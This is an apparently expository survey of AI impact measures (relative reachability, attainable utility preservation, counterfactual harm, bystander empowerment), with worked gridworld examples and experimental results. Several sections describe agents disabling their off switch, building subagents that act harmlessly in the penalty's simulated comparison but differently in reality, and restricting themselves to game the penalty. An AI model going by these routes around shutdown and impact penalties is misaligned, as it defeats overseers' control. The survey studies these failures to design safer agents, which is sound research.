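Relative reachability began as an intuitive idea that worked in small environments. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tried to derive something similar from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. An agent that breaks a vase, for example, can't later put flowers in it. On this view, a side effect is anything that makes possible future tasks harder, so the designer has to describe those tasks instead of listing every kind of damage.

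The method works by imagining that the present task may end at any step. When it does, the agent receives a new task at random, which is to reach some goal state from wherever it now is. The agent earns an extra reward in proportion to how well it could do on average:

extra reward ∝ Σ F(i) × R(current state; goal i)

F(i) is the probability of task i, and in the experiments every state was equally likely to be the goal. If the only possible future task is to restore the starting state, the formula reduces to a reward for reversibility.

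In this form, the reward encourages interference. Suppose there are only two states, one with a sandwich on the table and one in which a person has eaten it. The agent can let the person eat the sandwich or keep it away from them. Both states are reachable only while the sandwich is uneaten, so the agent has a reason to withhold it. By the paper's formula, it does so whenever F(uneaten) > (1 − γ) × F(eaten). With γ = 0.9, the agent leaves the person alone only if future tasks that need the sandwich gone are at least ten times as likely as tasks that need it there.

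To remove this incentive, the researchers add an imaginary second agent. It starts from the baseline state, where the first agent has done nothing, and pursues the same future task. The reward arrives only when both agents have reached the goal. If they need N and N′ steps, the reward is worth γ^max(N, N′). If the person would have eaten the sandwich by default, the second agent can never complete a task that needs the sandwich, so the first agent gains nothing by saving it.

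The proof for deterministic worlds follows from that maximum. The larger of N and N′ is never smaller than N′, so no policy can earn more extra reward than doing nothing. The agent therefore has no reason to depart from the baseline except to complete its task. In these worlds, the extra reward also creates the same incentives as a penalty on relative reachability. In the room, doing nothing gives an average of 0.9025, toggling the lamp gives 0.855 and smashing the vase gives 0.4275. Compared with doing nothing, toggling the lamp falls short by 0.0475 and smashing the vase by 0.475, as in the table above.

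The argument fails when chance is involved, because random events can turn out differently in the two worlds. Suppose a visitor has a 10% chance of knocking over the vase. If the agent does nothing, a future task that needs an intact vase has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 probability of being possible in both worlds. If the agent guards the vase, the probability rises to 0.9, so the reward again favours interfering with the visitor. Using the same random seed in both worlds would remove this incentive.

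The experiments used deterministic worlds. Besides the sushi and box worlds, there was one with a vase on the shortest path to a goal, and two puzzles in which boxes stood between the agent and some coins. A coin disappears when the agent collects it, so the puzzles require irreversible acts. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent interfered (in the sushi world) or caused a side effect (in the others).

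| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | 2 boxes, 2 coins | 3 boxes, 3 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

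The reward for reversibility helped only in the vase world, the only environment where the agent could cause a side effect but could also finish its task without doing anything irreversible. In the coin puzzles, the agent did no better with this reward than without it, because picking up the first coin made the starting state unreachable.

The exact method stores a value for every pair of states, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states, so it ran out of memory with three boxes and three coins. The neural network instead estimates how reachable a goal is from a starting state, and the researchers trained it on ten sampled goals at a time. In the largest puzzle, it cut side effects by about two thirds. But it broke the vase in roughly one episode in eight. The exact method never did, so the failures come from the approximation rather than the definition.

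### Which states count, and for how much?

Even an exact calculation depends on how the designer divides the world into states. If the broken pieces of the vase can again lie in ten arrangements, the room has 22 states. Smashing the vase makes only two of them unreachable, so the undiscounted score for smashing it falls from 0.5 to 0.09. If the designer instead distinguishes ten places where an intact vase could stand and treats all arrangements of the broken pieces as the same, the score is 0.91.

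Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, argues that only human preferences can settle such choices. In his example, which Krakovna later repeated on AXRP, a robot can save time by kicking over a bucket so that its water spills into a pool. If people care only about the amount of water, the robot can reverse this by refilling the bucket. If the water had a carefully adjusted balance of salts for an industrial process, reversing it takes a lot of work. If the water came from the last bath of somebody's late husband, the robot can't reverse it at all. Always avoiding the bucket doesn't solve the problem, because almost every action is irreversible in some respect, and a robot that avoided all such actions would do almost nothing.

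Krakovna replied in the comments that a designer can lower the penalty weight so that the robot can kick the bucket of water when its task is urgent, such as putting out a fire. The designer can also weight individual states to reflect how much people value the water. She added that a system might infer the state weights from how people have already arranged the world. Armstrong agreed that this requires some knowledge of human preferences but not all of it, since people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

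The 2018 paper also offers a version of reachability that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state. If the closest the agent can get to a state is a distance δ away, the undiscounted reachability is e^−δ. If the designer sets the distance between the original water and pool water at 0.1, refilling the bucket restores about 90% of the reachability. For the bereaved owner, the distance might be 5, and refilling would restore less than 1%. Partial credit makes the measure usable when exact states never recur, but the results then depend heavily on the distances the designer chooses.

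Weights can't correct every error. Suppose the lamp's switch instead cuts off the power to a million homes, and pressing it again restores the power. The agent can still reach every state, so the undiscounted score is 0 whatever the weights. With discounting and equal weights, the power cut scores 0.0475, the same as the lamp. Krakovna acknowledged in 2018 that people may care about effects that don't reduce future options. The measure also ignores how much it costs to return to an earlier state. If the agent can replace the vase in one step by spending somebody's life savings, an intact vase still has a reachability of 0.9.

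These formulas also measure what the agent can reach rather than what other people can reach, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out about the future-task method. If an agent locks a person out of a room and keeps the key, the agent can still reach every state, so its undiscounted score is 0.

### Learning reachability from experience

A practical version would have to estimate reachability without a full list of states. One approach uses the order in which states appear in recorded behaviour. *Learning to Undo* (2025) explains that if one state nearly always comes before another, the change between them is probably irreversible, and if they come in either order equally often, it is probably reversible. This requires no labels or model of the world. But it can classify a reversible change as irreversible because the recorded agent never reverses it. For example,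 if the agent turns the lamp on but never off, turning it on looks as permanent as smashing the vase.

Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) describe another failure in *REVERSAL-BENCH*. When an object has fallen to the floor out of a robot's reach, every later observation looks the same, so the order of observations can't distinguish a permanent loss from a harmless pause. Their benchmark tests for this in the simulator by saving the current state, trying various ways to return to the starting conditions, then restoring the saved state and carrying on. Of the 44.9 million recorded steps checked this way, 28.3% were labelled irreversible failures. Some of these may have been reversible, since a failed search doesn't prove that no way back exists.

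In one experiment, a robot arm learned to move objects around a table with nobody to put fallen objects back. As the targets moved closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended in an irrecoverable state rose from 10% to 95%. The researchers then added a shelf that caught falling objects within the arm's reach. Objects left the table just as often, but the share of irrecoverable runs dropped to zero. A count of falls would have missed this difference, which reachability is supposed to measure. However, the labels cover only whether the robot can get back to its starting conditions, so they can test an estimate of unreachability but not one of relative reachability.

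*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a scalable estimate of reachability between every pair of states. Its system learns from recorded images how many steps it takes to get from one situation to another. Training pushes the estimate up for random pairs of images but keeps it at about one step for consecutive images. Suppose an agent walks onto thin ice and falls through. The fall takes one step, but no recording shows a way out, so nothing in training stops the estimate for the return journey from growing. The system therefore learns that the fall is irreversible without anyone labelling it as a failure.

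The estimate has to depend on direction. If getting out of the water seemed as quick as falling in, the fall would appear to delay the agent by at most one step. Chowdhury and colleagues use the estimate to help an agent reach its own goal, and their planner had the highest average success rate across nine simulated tasks. They don't use it to penalize side effects, but a designer could do so by converting an estimate of d steps into a reachability of γᵈ and averaging it over a sample of goals. Such a penalty would treat anything missing from the recordings as impossible. If the recordings never showed anyone mending a vase, breaking one would look permanent even when it could be repaired.

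All of these methods also assume that the agent can observe the state it is changing. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that this makes existing impact measures hard to apply to advanced agents, which work in open-ended environments that nobody can fully observe. Some recent methods estimate changes in value instead of tracking access to states. Tong and colleagues average the losses over a set of imagined value functions, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes relative reachability but bases its own method on attainable utility.

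## Does attainable utility give a better measure?

Relative reachability gives the lamp the same score as a power cut to a million homes, because it depends on which states the agent can reach and not on what those states are worth. Attainable utility, the most value an agent could obtain from a state for a given reward function, can differ between the two. If a reward function gives a point per step for every home with electricity, even a power cut that the agent can end one step later lowers its attainable utility by a million points. If another gives points for the money in somebody's account, spending their life savings to replace a vase also counts as a loss.

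Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built an impact penalty on this idea, called attainable utility preservation. They assume that designers will sometimes write the wrong reward and correct it later. Correcting the reward fixes the problem if a factory robot has gone to the wrong place, but not if it has broken expensive equipment on the way. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct reward. Because nobody has written that reward yet, the penalty preserves the agent's ability to pursue a set of stand-ins, called auxiliary rewards, in the hope that this also keeps it able to pursue the correct one.

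*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) supports this reasoning with a model in which the agent learns its true objective only after a delay. Until then, it should stay able to achieve a wide range of objectives, any of which might be the true one.

### Scoring the lamp and the vase

Suppose the lamp-and-vase room has three auxiliary rewards. One gives a point for each step the lamp is on, another for each step the vase is intact, and the third for each step the vase is broken. The discount factor is 0.9, and the room starts with the lamp off and the vase intact. The table gives the attainable utility of the state that each action leads to.

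| Auxiliary reward | After doing nothing | After toggling | After smashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Vase intact | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Vase broken | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Average change | | 1/3 | 11/3 |
| Average loss | | 0 | 10/3 |

Smashing the vase scores eleven times as much as toggling the lamp. Almost all of that score comes from the second row, because an agent that wants an intact vase can never have one again. The score also keeps rising with the damage, whereas relative reachability soon levels off. In a room with a hundred vases and one auxiliary reward for each, every vase that breaks adds 0.1 to the average loss.

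The published penalty compares actions instead of states. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total discounted reward the agent can expect from auxiliary reward i if it takes action a in state s and then does whatever is best for i. The agent trains on its task reward R minus a scaled penalty:

R(s, a) − β × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

The denominator stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. In the table, the values after doing nothing add up to 28, so toggling scores 1/28 and smashing 11/28, and multiplying every reward by ten changes neither score. But adding a point per step to each reward raises the total to 58 and roughly halves both scores, although it doesn't change which policies are best. Turner and colleagues also let the designer divide by the penalty for some mild action. If toggling the lamp is the unit, smashing the vase scores 11 with or without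 the extra points.

The agent can learn all of this by ordinary Q-learning, without a model of the world. It keeps one table of estimates for each auxiliary reward and one for the penalized task reward. After each step, it moves each table's estimate for the action taken towards that table's reward plus γ times its best estimate for the next state. The no-op is an action like any other, so the tables already contain the baseline. Turner and colleagues prove that the estimates converge under the usual conditions for Q-learning.

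### One formula for two measures

Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility are both cases of a "value-difference" measure:

deviation = Σ wₓ × f(Vₓ(baseline state) − Vₓ(actual state))

Here x ranges over sources of value, wₓ is a weight, and f turns each difference into a score. For relative reachability, each x is a state, Vₓ is how reachable that state is, and f(d) = max(d, 0), which counts only losses. For attainable utility, each x is a reward function, Vₓ is the highest total reward the agent can get from it, and f(d) = |d|, which also counts gains. The weights are equal in both. If the designer supplies one reward function per state, each giving a single point when the agent first reaches that state, attainable utility is the same as reachability.

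### Why gains count too

Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses so that the agent is penalized for disabling its off switch, even though nobody minds if it gets better at pursuing the correct reward. Suppose people are about to switch off the agent in the room, and an agent that is off collects no auxiliary reward. If the agent does nothing, its three attainable utilities fall to 0. If it disables the switch, they stay at 9, 10 and 9. Disabling the switch causes no loss compared with doing nothing, so a measure that counts only losses gives it a score of 0. With gains included, the score is 28/3, or about 9.3, far more than for smashing the vase.

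The same rule discourages the agent from switching itself off when people would have left it on, because that would be a loss of 28/3. But the protection depends on what would happen by default. If there is only a 1% chance that people will press the switch at the next step, disabling it scores about 0.09, which is less than toggling the lamp. An agent could therefore disable the switch with a low score before anybody wanted to use it, unless the comparison covers enough future steps for the chance of a shutdown to add up.

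Delay also weakens the penalty because attainable utility assumes that from the next step on, the agent does whatever is best for the auxiliary reward, which may include disabling the switch. If the shutdown is two steps away, doing nothing now loses very little, because the agent could still disable the switch in time. In an example from *Conservative Agency* where the only auxiliary reward is for staying on, the penalty for disabling the switch early is 1 instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Inaction rollouts fix this because they end with the agent still running in one simulation and off in the other.

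Krakovna and colleagues tested both attainable utility and relative reachability in an off-switch world that Turner and colleagues had designed. With either measure and the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch only if the penalty ignored gains. This pattern did not hold in another test world, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. The benefit of counting gains therefore depends partly on how the test represents a shutdown.

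The drawback of counting gains is that it penalizes avoiding an ordinary obstacle as well as disabling an off switch. If a falling crate is about to trap a robot permanently, stepping aside raises the robot's attainable utility compared with doing nothing, just as disabling a switch would. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses the two-sided version, on the grounds that it helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular abilities.

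### Five small worlds

To find out which parts of the design matter, Turner and colleagues ran an ablation study, in which researchers change one component at a time and see what breaks. They used five gridworlds. In these, the agent should avoid:

- pushing a box into a corner
- bumping into a person who is pacing up and down
- disabling its off switch
- putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt
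- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

The agent earned 1 point for its task and lost 2 hidden points for the side effect. The researchers set β to 0.67 and drew 30 auxiliary rewards at random, each giving every state a value between 0 and 1. Most agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The exceptions were the agent with no penalty and a "model-free" one, which used only the learned tables and compared a single step.

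| Agent | Box | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attainable utility penalty | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Counting losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Model-free | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
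| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The full penalty used the stepwise baseline with rollouts and counted changes in both directions. Most of the failures have familiar causes. The starting-state baseline led the agent to interfere with the pallet, the inaction baseline led to offsetting with the vase, and both agents that counted only losses disabled the switch. An agent could pass the off-switch test only by giving up its task, since it couldn't reach the goal without disabling the switch.

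The table is weaker evidence for attainable utility than it looks. The tested version of relative reachability used an inaction baseline and counted only losses, and Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their design choices. The advantage they claim for attainable utility is mainly practical, because relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, while attainable utility requires only one set of estimates per auxiliary reward.

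The off-switch results also depend on implementation. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents left the switch alone under every penalty with a starting-state baseline, probably because disabling it is irreversible. The starting-state agent in the table, however, disabled it.

In these worlds, no agent would finish its task if the penalty weight β was above 1. Reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could collect no auxiliary reward. The scaled penalty for finishing was therefore exactly β, which left a total reward of 1 − β. The model-free agent stopped disabling its off switch only when β was above 1, and by then it had no reason to reach the goal.

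### Why would random rewards protect a vase?

The auxiliary rewards in these experiments were random numbers with no connection to boxes or people. Turner and colleagues found that five were enough, which is surprisingly few given that none was designed to resemble "don't trap the box". Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to correlate with the ability to achieve others. For example, breaking a machine makes it harder to produce anything the machine could have made.

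As a rough illustration, suppose each of the room's four states has an independent random reward and γ is close to 1, so that attainable utility depends almost entirely on the best state the agent can reach. That state has an intact vase half the time. Breaking the vase therefore has an even chance of causing a large loss under one random reward function, and a 97% chance of causing one under at least one of five. Toggling the lamp causes no such loss under any of them, because the agent can toggle it back.

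The result again depends on how the world is described. If the broken pieces can lie in ten arrangements, only 2 of the 22 states contain an intact vase, and the chance that five random rewards detect the loss drops to 38%. Random rewards are most likely to detect damage that removes a large share of the described states.

A reversible action gets a small penalty whatever the rewards are. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove that for any reward function that gives between 0 and 1 per step, the attainable utilities of two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) if the agent can get from either state to the other within k steps. The agent can always go back and carry on, so it misses at most k steps of reward. For the lamp, k is 1 and the limit is 1, which is exactly the change in the table for the room. If mending the vase took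 ten steps, the limit would be about 6.5.

### From dozens of states to billions

Those gridworlds had only dozens of states. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a benchmark for side effects, concluded that relative reachability and attainable utility both needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. The 2020 study set out to do that research.

SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy the cells next to it. It earns reward for building grey patterns in marked areas or for removing red cells. Green patterns earn it nothing, but the researchers used them to calculate a hidden score for side effects. This score was the transport distance between the green cells at the end of the episode and the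 green cells as they would have been if the world had evolved by itself. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

Random rewards over such complicated observations would have been too hard to learn, so the researchers generated a reward automatically. The agent took random actions for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to maximize this reward, then 3.9 million steps learning its actual task with the penalty, while β rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

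The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those with no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

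The researchers also tried a simple penalty on the number of cells that differed from the starting state. An agent with this penalty caused fewer side effects than one with the attainable utility penalty in two of the tasks where nothing changed by itself, but it earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it usually earned no reward.

These results were the first strong sign that the method could work outside tiny worlds, and the agent achieved them without being told that green cells mattered. In the main comparison, however, the researchers tested agents on the same eight levels used for training. When they used more levels, side effects tended to increase, though agents with even the worst penalty settings caused fewer than agents with no penalty. Results also varied with the random set of levels, and at high values of β the agent stopped moving entirely.

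The explanation for random rewards doesn't fit the results in SafeLife. In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary rewards reduced side effects, as expected if each one covers more possible goals. In SafeLife, one reward worked well, but four or eight worked badly. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who didn't claim to know the reason. They suspect that destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for most reward functions at once, which would explain why one reward is enough but not why eight are worse. The agent also learned its task faster once the penalty began, so the penalty may have guided its learning in some way unrelated to side effects.

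### A helper that the penalty misses

Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent itself could achieve. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, argues that an agent could get around this measure by building a second machine, called a subagent, to act for it. The subagent's abilities count towards the agent's attainable utility only if the agent can direct them or benefit from them. If the subagent doesn't take orders, the agent may be no more able to pursue any auxiliary reward than before. Its attainable utility then stays the same while the subagent changes the world.

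The stepwise baseline is especially vulnerable. Once the agent has built the helper, it can stay idle for the rest of the episode. The actual world and the baseline are identical at each later step, so the penalty is 0 even if the helper smashes the vase. Only building the helper can trigger a penalty. Rollouts should catch this by predicting what the helper will do, but Armstrong argues that a capable agent could design a helper that behaves harmlessly in the imagined comparison and differently in reality.

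The inaction baseline protects better against damage by the helper. If the helper smashes the vase, the agent can no longer keep it intact, and this loss counts at every later step because the vase is whole in the baseline. But the helper still makes the limit on gains much weaker. A penalty that was supposed to stop the agent from being *able* to do something now only stops the helper from *doing* it. Armstrong concludes that this undermines attainable utility more than relative reachability, because attainable utility is meant to limit the agent's power, whereas relative reachability is meant to preserve options. Anyone who chooses the inaction baseline to protect against damage also has to deal with offsetting.

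The natural fix is to add the helper's abilities to the agent's, but this requires a definition of a helper. Armstrong imagines that the agent sets a boulder rolling past a button. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could do if it decided to press the button. A machine with a fixed program has no more choice than the boulder, yet it can do far more harm. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong rejects another fix for the same reason, and says the general problem of identifying a subagent is probably unsolvable. He adds that a penalty for building the helper isn't enough unless it exceeds the total penalty the agent would incur by acting alone. If acting alone would incur a penalty of 0.5 at each of 20 steps, the agent can reduce its total penalty from 10 to 5 by building a helper that incurs a single penalty of 5.

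An agent can exploit the same weakness without a helper, by restricting itself. Suppose a robot has to walk past a button that cuts off a city's power, and an auxiliary reward gives 1 point for pressing it. The robot starts eight steps away, where this reward's attainable utility is 0.9⁸ = 0.43, and passes within two steps, where the attainable utility is 0.81. A stepwise penalty on every change adds up to 0.38 as the robot approaches the button and another 0.38 as it walks away, or 0.76 in total. If the robot first jams its arm so that it can never press the button, it receives a single penalty of 0.43 and no further penalty for walking past.

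Preferences like these are dynamically inconsistent, meaning the agent would accept a loss now to limit its own choices later. This case is strange because the robot never intended to press the button and gives up the option only to change the comparison. That may be harmless or even welcome here, since a robot that can't press the button is safer. The danger is that an agent could give up exactly those abilities that the auxiliary rewards measure, while gaining others that they don't.

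Armstrong worked out these cases by reasoning about small invented worlds, not by training agents. With many auxiliary rewards, a helper would have to satisfy many conditions at once. But Armstrong points out that a more capable agent could satisfy more of them, and that the helper only has to bring the penalty below that of the alternatives, not to zero.

### How Turner responded

A commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that any simple formula could handle helpers. If a child breaks a vase, whether the parents are responsible depends on the child's age and much else, so a robust measure might need to include many details of the environment. Turner replied that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and called responsibility a red herring. SafeLife supports the first claim, but its tasks didn't test whether an agent would build a helper.

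Turner's more substantial response was to change the auxiliary reward. An agent gains power to pursue its own goal, so the penalty could use the agent's own task reward and penalize the agent for becoming better able to obtain it. The agent could not then gain power useful for its goal without changing the power that the penalty measures. In the off-switch world, the revised penalty stopped the agent from disabling the switch at weights above 0.125, compared with 1 for the model-free version, though Turner had also changed the scaling.

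Krakovna objected that this version gives up the original purpose of avoiding side effects. In the room, for example, if the agent's task is to keep the lamp on, the only auxiliary reward is "lamp on", so toggling the lamp scores 1 and smashing the vase scores 0. In Krakovna's example, an AI that designs viruses would be penalized for reading biology textbooks, which make it better at its job, but not for accidentally letting a virus escape. Turner agreed that the new version was unsuitable for side effects of this kind, and intended it for very capable systems whose main danger is that they seize power.

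The change didn't remove the loophole for helpers either, since doing nothing still brings the penalty to zero. Turner largely accepted this but expected a better design to fix it. Two years later, in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner presented attainable utility preservation as a way to reduce an agent's impact. Turner also acknowledged having no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

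Turner has since questioned the argument's underlying assumption that a reward function specifies what a trained agent wants. On this later view, rewards shape an agent during training, but the agent need not end up pursuing them. If so, an agent trained with an impact penalty may not care about the penalty, and might only have learned habits that kept the penalty low in training.

### Which rewards, and whose?

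Even with a perfect baseline and no helpers, the score depends on the choice and scale of the auxiliary rewards, just as Armstrong and Levinstein's measure depended on its utility functions. If the auxiliary reward for a lit lamp is 100 points per step instead of 1, toggling the lamp scores higher than smashing the vase. The scaling term doesn't restore the original order, because it divides both scores by the same number.

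Turner and colleagues suggest choosing rewards that relate loosely to the job. A factory could train a robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keep what it learned about each. If the robot later took on a more ambitious task, the penalty would discourage it from breaking vases, making a mess or damaging the widget machines. Choosing such rewards takes less work than listing every possible accident, because one reward for widgets covers anything that would stop the robot from making them, although the penalty protects only what the earlier jobs required.

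A larger problem, shared with relative reachability, is that attainable utility measures only the agent's own abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* proposes putting the effect on the people concerned first, as a constraint within which the agent pursues its own objective. With a penalty, by contrast, a large enough task reward can outweigh the harm.

The agent's abilities are a reasonable stand-in for people's when people can act only through the agent, but a poor one when people can act for themselves. SafeLife is an example of the first case, because nobody but the agent can tend the green patterns. In the second case, an agent that locks a person out of the room and keeps the key still scores 0, although the person's attainable utility for a lit lamp has dropped from 9 to 0. Detecting that loss requires an estimate of what the person could have done, which the agent's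 own value tables don't contain.

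## How much do people lose through an agent's presence?

A measure has to track the person locked out of the lamp-and-vase room, instead of the agent, to detect what that person has lost. It can compare either how well off the person ends up or what they can still do with what would have been true without the agent. Both comparisons require a model of people as well as a model of the room.

### Counterfactual harm

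Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off had the agent not performed it. They replace "not performed it" with a default action, which might be a no-op, a placebo or a hospital's usual treatment. If action a led to outcome y, then:

harm = average over y* of max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

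Here y* is the outcome the default action would have led to on the same occasion, given everything known about what happened, and U is the utility function of the person affected. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the default.

Suppose a disease kills half of all untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug, 80% survive. Count survival as 1 and death as 0. The milder drug kills no one who would have lived and saves 60% of the half who would have died, so its harm is 0 and its benefit is 0.3. The stronger drug kills 20% of the half who would have lived, a harm of 0.1, and saves 80% of the half who would have died, a benefit of 0.4. An agent that maximizes survival has no reason to prefer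 either drug. Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the agent's utility, so with any λ above zero the agent chooses the milder drug.

Avoiding harm in this sense differs from avoiding risk. In another example, Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the return by up to 20, add a guaranteed $10 to it, or cancel the investment and refund her $80. Cancelling removes all the risk, but its expected harm is about $51 because Alice would often have made more. Multiplying by 20 has an expected harm of about $158, all from cases where she would have lost money anyway and now loses twenty times as much. Adding $10 never leaves her worse off, and an assistant with λ above about 12 will choose it.

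The harm figure depends on a causal model as well as outcome statistics. A trial in which 50% of untreated and 20% of treated patients die is consistent with any harm from 0 to 0.2. Richens and colleagues describe how to calculate an upper limit on the harm when the model is unknown.

### Better off than what?

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, describe a military drone that bombs what might be a rebel camp. The camp turns out to hold refugees, whom the rebels were about to kill. The refugees would have died anyway, so a simple comparison with inaction gives a harm of 0. The robot with a backup raised the same problem. Beckers and colleagues think the drone clearly harmed the refugees. Their definition of causation lets us hold some actual facts fixed when we imagine the drone doing nothing. If we hold fixed that the rebels killed nobody, the refugees survive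 without the bombing. Richens and colleagues also have a more complicated version of their measure for cases like this, but Beckers and colleagues consider its account of causation too simple.

Beckers and colleagues also replace the default action with a default utility, so that an event harms someone if it causes their utility to be lower than this default. Suppose a self-driving car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, would need up to 10 seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, his injuries would have been much worse. But Bob says he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt if the car had alerted him. A similar dispute arises when a diagnostic system that is more accurate than doctors overall misses a tumour that a doctor would probably have caught. The family compares the patient's death with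 what a doctor would have achieved, while the hospital compares it with what could have happened under the best available policy.

On this account, such disputes are disagreements about the default, and Beckers and colleagues consider it a strength that their definition makes them explicit. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), which extends the definition to amounts of harm, bases one default on the custom of tipping waiters 20%. A court can debate a default on similar grounds. The freedom to choose is more of a problem for a safety metric, because a developer could pick a default that its system seldom falls below.

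### Helping one person by blocking another

Harm depends on what people want, which an assistant may not know. Some researchers therefore train assistants to increase a person's empowerment, or a similar quantity, whatever the person's goals. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests how this affects a bystander. By the paper's definition, an assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander has less empowerment than they would with a reference assistant, which acts at random in the experiments.

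In their gridworlds, the assistant helps a user who starts out trapped in a corner, while a bystander moves around the same space. Each person earns a reward for reaching a goal, and in some worlds must collect a key first. One person's success doesn't prevent the other's. The researchers varied what the assistant could do.

| The assistant's abilities | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Push and pull boxes next to it | It pushed a box into a corridor, shutting the bystander in, and left it there |
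| Push boxes only | It helped the user less, but disempowered the bystander about as much |
| Move any box, without having a body | It disempowered the bystander |
| Move any box, or freeze the bystander for four steps | It froze the bystander more and more often |

The researchers tried four objectives: an estimate of the user's empowerment, the variance of the user's final positions, the number of states the user could reach, and the entropy of the user's final state. All four reduced the bystander's empowerment in all four worlds. In the first world, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without pushing the box, but nothing in its objective favored doing so.

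Yang and colleagues then moved the key and the goal around in the first world to create 110 layouts. The assistant that maximized empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, or 96%. In the other four, the goal was in the corridor and stopped the assistant from blocking the way. The 96% is a share of layouts and doesn't measure how much control bystanders lost. It is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every layout had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, and the assistant couldn't see anyone's goal. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the effect requires a bottleneck.

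Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective largely solved the problem. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward than before, while the bystander earned more.

To estimate empowerment, the program lets a person take one action, then has everybody move at random and records where the person ends up. Random movement is a strong assumption, since the simulated people actually took the shortest path to their goals. The baseline for comparison is an assistant that acts at random, which can stand in a corridor or push a box into it. If it does, the result understates the bystander's loss relative to having no assistant.

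### An assistant that protects everybody's options

Heitzig and Potham build the other people into the objective from the start. They measure each person's power, I, by the goals that person could attain, then combine everyone's power into one number:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over all the people, and ξ (xi) is a positive number that sets how much weight the least powerful get. Suppose ξ = 1 and two people each have 1 bit of power, which is a choice between two goals. The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so P is 0. If one of them loses that choice, their term rises from 1/2 to 1, and no gain for the other can bring the sum back down to 1.

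This protection weakens when more people are involved. Suppose three people each have 1 bit, which makes the sum 1.5. Taking one person's last choice and giving the other two 3 bits each reduces the sum to 1.25, so the trade scores better under the objective. ξ has to be about 20 to rule out such a trade no matter how much a million other people gain. The objective then depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power.

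Heitzig and Potham work out what an assistant with this objective would do in several simple situations. It would make binding commitments about how it will respond to orders, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would sometimes ask for confirmation. If people press the wrong button 10% of the time and γ is 0.99, one confirmation raises their capability for each goal from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly because of the extra delay.

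An assistant that maximized empowerment would offer people as many options as possible, whereas this one would limit the number to avoid overwhelming them. But the limit is high. Suppose a person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any other particular option, and ζ, the exponent that rewards reliability, has the recommended value of 2. The best number of options is then 19, and the person would get what they wanted only 53% of the time.

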